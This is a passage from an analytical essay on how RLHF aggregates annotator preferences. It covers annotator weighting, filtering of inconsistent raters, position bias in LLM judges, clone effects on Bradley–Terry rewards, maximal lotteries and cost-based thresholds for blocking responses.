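| Evidence about a community's views | whether repeating offensive words from popular music is offensive | how many people each annotator stands for | only as far as equal weights give a better estimate |
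| Authority | whether to take a stance on a political controversy | equal standing of the people represented | yes, among those people |

Coyne's main example of extension is OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cutoff when choosing annotators. Such screening is unobjectionable if annotators act on behalf of the designers, who may overrule them whenever they like, but it would defeat the purpose if annotators were supposed to represent the public. Coyne also warns that a company that screens annotators this way and then presents the result as the public's judgment appears to shift responsibility to people who never had any control.

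Under the authority model, accuracy is no reason to give an annotator more weight. Coyne thinks that no annotator has authority alone, but that a group can acquire it by being a random or representative selection of the population, provided that the designers consent. This authority does not depend on how often each annotator is right, just as a citizen's vote does not count for less if she fails a civics test.

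Weighting annotators is difficult when one question calls for several roles. Whether an answer is harmful depends partly on what would happen if someone followed it, which experts may know better, and partly on how much risk is acceptable, a judgment in which expertise gives nobody a larger say. Coyne proposes asking about such dimensions separately and treating each according to its own model. That seems right to me in principle, though the developer still has to decide how much each dimension counts.

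### Reweighting a skewed sample

Unequal weights can also serve equality by correcting for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose half of a population is under 40, but 80 of the 100 annotators are. If 56 of the younger annotators and 4 of the older ones prefer response a, it wins with 60 percent when every annotator counts equally. If the two age groups are instead weighted to match their shares of the population, support for a falls to 45 percent and it loses.

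To correct the sample, the developer weights each annotator by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Younger annotators get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and older ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Support for response a falls to 45 percent, so the other response wins.

Reweighting violates anonymity among annotators. If an older annotator who opposes option a swaps ballots with a younger one who supports it, support for a rises from 45 to about 47 percent. But each younger annotator represents 6,250 people and each older one 25,000, so equal weights would give a younger person's preferences four times as much expected influence as an older person's. If annotators matter as representatives, equality among the people they represent matters more than equality among annotators, and reweighting is justified.

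However, the correction makes the estimate less precise. The usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives 64 here, so the weighted sample is about as precise as a random sample of 64 people. The correction also assumes that the 20 older annotators resemble older people in general, and that the developer has chosen categories that matter. *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for caution. The researchers had 100 people rate the same 150 prompts for harmfulness and recorded their demographic and psychological traits. The traits alone explained 2.3 percent of the variance in ratings, or 6.9 percent with interactions between traits. Li and colleagues note that most of the variation was between prompts, which limits how large these figures could be. Still, reweighting by traits can correct only differences of opinion that the traits predict.

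Conitzer and colleagues propose a more elaborate version, in which the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, generates a set of characteristics representative of everyone affected, and combines the predicted ratings. The simulated people can then count equally even though the real annotators do not. A more representative sample of annotators would avoid some of the guesswork, and Conitzer and colleagues suggest drawing on methods for selecting citizens' assemblies.

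### Removing inconsistent raters

Some answers may not express any preference. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Removing such ratings need not violate equality, because there is no stable opinion to represent, but the filter must be able to tell them apart from unusual opinions.

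Ghafouri and colleagues tested how filtering out inconsistent annotators affects the PluriHarms ratings. They sorted prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each annotator's ratings varied within a theme. An annotator's inconsistency ratio is this variation divided by the variation in random sets of the same annotator's ratings. Annotators below the median ratio rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on the 100-point scale than those above it, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65. Removing the inconsistent half therefore makes the collective judgment stricter.

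The main text reports that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6 percent of prompts, but the appendix does not support that number. It describes a simulation with random panels of five annotators, in which a prompt counted as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels of only consistent annotators flipped the label for 17 of 150 prompts (11.3 percent), and panels of only inconsistent annotators flipped it for 11. Adding the two results gives 28 prompts, or 18.7 percent, which may be the source of the published figure, though the paper does not explain it. On the appendix's numbers, filtering flips the label for about 11 percent of prompts, which is still a large effect for a step that many developers would regard as cleaning the data.

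I also doubt that the ratio measures carelessness. Li and colleagues chose prompts that ranged from benign to clearly harmful. An annotator who rates everything about self-harm as dangerous gets a lower ratio than one who distinguishes a request for prevention advice from a request for instructions. Filtering on this ratio could therefore remove some of the more careful annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting by such measures improves reward models.

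More direct evidence of instability comes from three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged equivalent in meaning. On these, 16.7 percent of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Such differences are hard to explain by annotators' values, although three pairs is a very small sample.

Filters based on agreement pose a greater risk to minorities. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested three ways of detecting spam annotators on fairly subjective tasks. Many methods were about equally accurate at finding spammers, but some were far more likely than others to remove honest annotators who disagreed with the rest. Spammers' answers were often less random than those of honest annotators, so a method that flags erratic answers can remove honest annotators instead.

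The best reply is to check whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 percent of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person, which would add about $250 to a $5,000 project. An annotator with rare but stable opinions passes this test, but so does someone who consistently misunderstands the instructions. People may also have real but unsettled views on hard questions, so a low score is a better reason to review an annotator's work than to remove them automatically.

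Equal weights don't guarantee minorities much either, since a permanent minority can lose every vote. Coyne notes that diversity may sometimes require giving small groups more influence than their numbers would give them. Concern for minorities therefore counts against particular unequal weights, and in some cases it supports others.

### Who sets the weights

A developer who is free to choose weights can use them to get the result she wants. Equal weights are harder to abuse, because she has nothing to adjust once recruitment is over. But recruitment and workloads set implicit weights anyway, and stating weights openly at least lets others object. Coyne describes "jury learning", a method by Gordon and colleagues that models every annotator and has the developer specify which groups should decide and in what proportions.

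An older project, *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit, Kahng and colleagues, 2019), let the participants set the weights themselves. The researchers worked with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit that passes surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that distribute it. The 23 participants came from four groups: the non-profit's staff, recipient organisations, volunteer drivers and donors. Each participant helped to build a model of their own priorities, such as short journeys or high poverty in the area served. For every donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings.

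Lee and colleagues then asked participants how much each group's votes should count. All but one thought the weights should depend on people's roles. On average they gave 46 percent of the votes to staff, 24 percent to recipient organisations, 19 percent to volunteers and 11 percent to donors. Three staff members took part, so each had about 15 percent of the votes. With one vote per participant, the three together would have had 13 percent.

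Participants mostly justified the unequal weights by differences in knowledge, since staff understood the whole operation and donors had no involvement once the food left their doors. Fourteen of the 15 people asked, including the donors themselves, put donors last or tied for last. This is some evidence that people can accept unequal weights, even to their own disadvantage, when they have helped to choose them. The researchers averaged everyone's proposals, so participants had an equal say on the weights, though not equal votes on donations.

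The people who ate the food had no say on either. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally knew nothing about how the food reached them, and the non-profit lacked their contact details. Staff of the recipient organisations spoke for them. Those reasons are understandable in a small first trial, but the clients had the most at stake in where the food went, and a fair vote on the weights did not help them because they could not take part in it.

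## Where responses are treated unequally, and when that is justified

Under a neutral rule, an option can gain an advantage only from the preferences on the ballots. Conitzer and colleagues give clones and anonymity a section each among the social choice concepts they consider relevant to AI, but they do not treat neutrality as a separate topic.

### Names and contents

A rule can add a preference based on a response's name or its content. To separate the two, let x list the responses' features, such as length or topic, and let the rule f take both the ballots and x as input.

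- Strict neutrality: f(ρ(B), x) = ρ(f(B, x)). The names move on the ballots, and the features stay where they were.
- Joint neutrality: f(ρ(B), ρ(x)) = ρ(f(B, x)). The features move with the names.

The rule "the short answer wins unless all three annotators prefer the long one" fails strict neutrality. It passes joint neutrality, because if the responses swap names and each keeps its length, the short answer still wins. A rule that favours whichever response comes first in a file fails both. Joint neutrality is a weak requirement, since any rule that uses only the ballots and the text of the responses passes. Failing it is a bad sign, but failing strict neutrality may not be a problem.

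### Order of presentation

The order in which an annotator sees two responses can change the verdict, even though it is not a property of either response. The effect is especially large when language models judge responses in place of people. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) compared three such models with human voters on pairs in random order. Overall, the humans picked the second response almost exactly half of the time. All three models favoured the second response, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it over 60 percent of the time.

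Other models favor the first response. The evaluator in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), which was trained on human preference pairs, chose the first response in 75.8 percent of pairs. The paper's first version always showed the response people preferred first during testing, and most of its reported 94.9 percent accuracy came from that order. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), one reward model scored 75.8 or 29.6 on the same benchmark, depending on the order of the responses.

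The usual remedy is to randomise the order, as *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did when collecting programmers' votes on code completions. Randomising makes the bias symmetric but does not remove it. Suppose the better response leads by one point, which should give it 73 percent of the votes, and the first position is worth another point. When the better response comes first, its apparent lead is two points and it gets 88 percent. When it comes second, its apparent lead is zero and it gets 50 percent. Its average is 69 percent, so it still wins if there are many votes, but by a smaller margin. With a model as judge, the developer can instead score both orders and take half the difference, which cancels any constant bonus for position. Nobody has a reason to want order effects, so this unequal treatment is an error to correct.

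### The pool of candidates

Bradley–Terry training is strictly neutral if every response has its own free score, but the result still depends on the pool of responses the developer chose to compare. This is because the training ranks responses by Borda score, the share of comparisons a response wins against an opponent drawn from that pool. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof, assuming the developer knows what share of annotators prefers each response in each pair.

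1. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score r(y) is zero. For every response y, the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over opponents z from the pool therefore equals the average share of annotators who prefer y to z. That second average is the Borda score of y.
2. Let F(t) be the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the pool. F is the same function for every response, and it increases with t.
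3. The Borda score of y is F(r(y)), so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward.

Suppose 45 percent of annotators rank A over B over C, 15 percent A over C over B, 30 percent B over C over A, and 10 percent C over B over A. Now add a near-copy of C, which annotators rank directly above C half the time and directly below it the other half.

| Response | Summed win rates, pool of A, B, C | With a near-copy of C |
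|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 | 1.80 |
| B | 0.40 + 0.75 = 1.15 | 1.90 |
| C | 0.40 + 0.25 = 0.65 | 1.15 |

Sixty percent of annotators rank A first, but adding the copy of C gives B the highest reward, because B beats C by a larger margin than A does and that margin now counts twice. Neutrality does not prevent this, because it only covers what happens when the same responses are given different names, not when someone adds a response.

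Which option gains from a clone depends on the voting rule. Conitzer and colleagues describe diners who prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one by 52 to 48 percent. If the Chinese restaurant's two floors are listed as separate options and each diner votes for one option, the Chinese vote splits and the Indian restaurant wins. Under plurality, a clone hurts the option it copies, while under Borda it helps whichever option beats the copy most heavily. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) looked for vote splitting in *Similar Models, Broken Odds* by having language models choose among three answers, two of them from closely related models. The near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, but the effect was small. The shift was 0.10 in log-odds, enough to turn an even contest into about 52.5 to 47.5.

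Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that if only the majority label for each pair is kept, reward training follows a different rule, the Copeland rule, which counts majority wins. Under this rule, A wins in the example with or without the copy. They note that most pairs get only one label, which is automatically the majority label, and offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice. This is less reassuring when annotators disagree, because one annotator's label may not match the population's majority. If a different annotator judges each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6).

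Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, keep the Bradley–Terry loss but multiply the loss on each comparison by the uniqueness weights of both responses. A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other candidate. The trained model then ranks responses by a weighted win rate, in which beating a group of similar responses counts only once. In one of their examples, candidates at three corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the last one is added at (0.9, 1), the copy has a weight of 0.395 and the original's weight falls to 0.025. The two weights are very uneven, but they add up to 0.42, which is close to the 0.375 the original had alone.

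In the example with A, B and C, suppose the three answers each represent a third of the space, so C and its copy get a weight of a sixth each. A's weighted win rate is then 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.400, and B's is 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.383, so A wins again. More generally, if w is the total weight of C and its copies, and a comparison of a response with itself counts as a tie, A's lead over B is 0.1 − 0.25w, so A wins as long as w is below 40 percent. Without weights, adding the copy raised w from a third to a half, which is above that threshold.

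Under the formula, if C's region makes up 45 percent of the space, B wins however many copies there are. The developer, not the method, determines the region's size when she chooses a numerical representation of the responses and the boundaries of the space. Uniqueness weights therefore fail strict neutrality but pass the joint version. This seems a good tradeoff, because even a rough measure of similarity is a better basis for a decision than the number of paraphrases a model happens to produce.

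How often clones change a real reward model is unknown. Procaccia and colleagues tested one prompt, "Describe Paris", using a language model to simulate three types of annotator who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Standard training gave romance the highest average reward, but art came first after they added near-copies of responses. When they weighted responses by uniqueness, the rewards barely changed. They chose this case to show the problem and note that ordinary answers to the prompt may not divide so neatly by topic.

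Near-copies are also not entirely redundant. In 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare two models' answers, Bakshi and colleagues found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as Bradley–Terry scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 model in 64.7 percent of decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent. This is probably because people compare similar answers on the few details that differ. The study looked at models across many prompts, so it is only a hypothesis that the same holds for responses to a single prompt.

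A developer can also improve the pool of candidate responses. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that a model's default responses are too alike for the model to learn some common preferences in training, and that deliberately sampling dissimilar candidates helps. Reweighting cannot solve this problem, because annotators cannot vote for an answer that is not in the pool.

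### Reward models that cannot express every ranking

A real reward model computes scores from features so that it can score responses no annotator has seen, which means it cannot set each response's score independently. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal example of this limitation. Three responses have a single feature with values 0, 1 and 2, and the reward is θ times the feature. If θ is positive, the order is 2, 1, 0, and if θ is negative, it is 0, 1, 2. The model cannot produce the other four of the six possible rankings, so the middle response can never win.

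Suppose the feature is length, and everyone ranks the medium answer first, the short one second and the long one last. Fitting θ to these comparisons by logistic loss gives about −0.76, so the short answer gets the highest reward although everyone prefers the medium one. If the short and medium answers swap places on every ballot, strict neutrality requires the winner to change, but the short answer wins again.

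A reward model can score a response below one that everyone likes less, even if the model can represent each annotator's preferences. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, prove this for linear rewards trained with the logistic loss, or any similar convex loss, when every annotator's own ranking comes from a linear reward. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the mechanism. Suppose one group of annotators values two features equally, while another dislikes the first feature and ignores the second. Their disagreements over a few very different responses dominate the loss, and with suitable group sizes the fitted reward ends up valuing only the first feature. Of two nearly identical responses, both groups prefer the one with slightly less of the first feature and a good deal more of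 the second, but it gets the lower score. This comparison affects the loss so little that the same response would score lower even if everyone's preference between the two were reversed.

More flexible models do not remove the problem in principle. Hollender and Kraiczy extend the result to polynomials of any fixed degree and to small neural networks with one hidden layer. They recover unanimity for linear rewards, but only in an idealised setting where comparisons point equally often in every direction and differ by equal amounts. Nasipuri and colleagues add a small correction to each response's linear score. The corrected scores can satisfy unanimity exactly, but the corrections do not carry over to new responses. On a real dataset, the linear part alone still produced 16 percent fewer violations than ordinary training.

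These are worst cases, and modern reward models learn their features along with the scores, so unanimous preferences may rarely be overridden in practice. But some departure from strict neutrality is unavoidable, because without assumptions about how features relate to quality, a model would have no basis for scoring a new response. Developers are responsible for checking whether those assumptions override clear majorities.

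### The base policy

Even a perfectly neutral reward model does not make the trained model neutral. Training keeps the model close to the base policy, and for two responses a and b the formula given earlier implies that

π(b)/π(a) = [π_base(b)/π_base(a)] · exp(β(r(b) − r(a)))

If the base policy gives a 90 percent and b 10 percent, and the two have equal rewards, they stay at 90 and 10. They reach parity when β(r(b) − r(a)) = ln 9 ≈ 2.20. If these are the only two responses and β = 1, Bradley–Terry training produces that reward gap when 90 percent of annotators prefer b. With β = 3, about 68 percent is enough, but a larger β also exaggerates majorities.

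Halpern and colleagues point out that the ratio of a response's new probability to its old one follows the Borda score. Annotators therefore control how much each response's probability changes, but not its starting value. The penalty makes sense because reward models are least reliable on responses unlike those that annotators compared. On a technical question, the starting probability may also be informative. On a contested moral or political question, it mostly reflects how often each view appeared in earlier training data, which is a poor reason to give one view nine times the exposure of another that annotators like equally well.

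This also applies to voting rules that return lotteries. A *maximal lottery* is a probability distribution over responses that no other distribution beats on average. Let M(y, z) be the share of annotators who prefer y to z minus the share who prefer z to y. A lottery p is maximal if, for every lottery q, the expected value of M(y, z) is at least zero when y is drawn from p and z from q. If one response beats every other by majority, it gets all the probability. If no response does because the majorities form a cycle, the lottery splits the probability among several responses. Suppose 30 percent of annotators rank A over B over C, 40 percent B over C over A, and 30 percent C over A over B. A beats B by 60 to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 70 to 30. The maximal lottery gives A and B 40 percent each and C 20 percent, and its expected margin against each of the three is zero.

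The rule is anonymous and strictly neutral because it depends only on the margins. Exact clones do not affect it, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-clones can. It does not give minorities a proportional share, since a response that beats every rival by 51 to 49 gets everything.

*Nash learning from human feedback* trains a model towards a maximal lottery by having it compete against itself for annotators' approval. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that without a penalty it mixes responses exactly when none beats all the others, whereas training on a reward tends to collapse to a single response. In practice developers add the same penalty for leaving the base policy, with a strength τ. At the equilibrium, a response's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(W/τ),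 where W is its win rate against the model's own output. With two responses that start at 90 and 10, and a share s of annotators who prefer the rarer one,

π(b)/π(a) = (1/9) · exp((s − ½)/τ)

With equal support, the two responses again stay at 90 and 10. To reach an equal share, the rarer response needs support of s = ½ + τ ln 9, which is 72 percent when τ = 0.1. If τ is above about 0.23, even unanimous support is not enough.

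### Defaults and unequal costs

Developers also favour some responses on purpose, most often by leaning towards caution when reviewers disagree about whether a response is harmful. The competence weights in the previous section were based on the assumptions that both answers were equally likely beforehand and that both mistakes were equally bad. Without these assumptions, the best rule is no longer neutral.

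Suppose n reviewers judge a response independently, each with accuracy p, and k of them vote "harmful". Let O be the prior odds that the response is harmful, and let C be how many times worse it is to release a harmful response than to block a harmless one.

1. By the same updating as for the competence weights, the odds of harm after the vote are O · (p/(1 − p))^(2k − n), where 2k − n is the lead of "harmful" over "harmless" votes.
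2. Blocking has the lower expected cost when these odds times C exceed 1.
3. Taking logarithms and solving for k, the developer should block when

k > n/2 − ln(O · C) / (2 ln(p/(1 − p)))

If the odds are even and the two kinds of error are equally bad, the last term is zero and the rule is simple majority. In another case, the odds are still even, but three reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time and a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless block. The threshold is then 1.5 − 0.79 = 0.71, so one vote is enough to block. After one such vote out of three, the chance of harm is only 20 percent, but releasing the response has an expected loss of 0.2 × 9 = 1.8, against 0.8 for blocking it.

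This rule is anonymous, but it treats "harmful" and "harmless" differently. Its expected loss is 0.28 per response, compared with 0.52 for majority rule. However, it blocks 49 percent of harmless responses, while majority rule blocks 10 percent.

The direction of the default depends on both the costs and how common harm is. If the cost ratio stays at nine, the threshold moves as follows.

| Share of reviewed responses that are harmful | Votes needed to block, out of three |
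|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 2 |
| 1% | 3 |

If 10 percent of the reviewed responses are harmful, the prior odds of one to nine exactly cancel the cost ratio, and majority rule is best again. At 1 percent, the same concern about harm supports a default in favour of release. That concern therefore justifies a low threshold only if the developer also has an estimate of how often the reviewed responses are harmful.

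The designers choose the default, and can get the result they want by choosing the costs. The threshold limits this somewhat, because with even prior odds every cost ratio between 4 and 64 gives the one-vote rule. The designers therefore have to defend a ratio above 4, but not the exact figure of nine. Choosing a ratio above 4 is a judgment about whose losses matter, since the person who gets no answer is often not the person a harmful answer would hurt. The designers can measure how often harm occurs but not the cost ratio, so they could ask annotators or the public for a ratio and use the median reply. The derivation also assumes that harm is a fact that reviewers detect with some accuracy. When reviewers disagree because their values differ, a one-vote threshold gives each of them a veto.

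### Fixing the permissible responses first

A common-sense reply to this worry is for the designers to first decide which responses are permissible, then hold a neutral vote among those. This is close to Bubboloni and Gori's weaker axiom, which requires equal treatment only within classes of options. Separating the two decisions makes the designers' preferences visible in one place and keeps them from biasing every comparison.

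A list of permissible responses gives the designers more power than a default does, because enough votes can overturn a default but can't bring back an excluded response. The list can also affect which permissible response wins. In the earlier example, B has the highest Borda score when the pool contains A, B, C and the copy of C. If the designers declare the copy impermissible, A wins, although nobody's opinion of A or B has changed and the voting rule treats the listed responses neutrally both times. A maximal lottery would pick A from either pool, because A beats every rival by majority. But when majority preferences form a cycle, removing one response can change the others' chances of being picked.

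The reply therefore works only if the designers draw the boundary before they see how the remaining responses fare, use a voting rule that is not sensitive to clones, and test the boundary for the symmetries they claim to respect. For example, if a response that criticises one political party is permissible, the same response with the other party's name should be too, unless the facts differ. This test requires neutrality only when the parties' names are swapped, so the designers can still treat instructions for making a poison differently from a recipe for soup.
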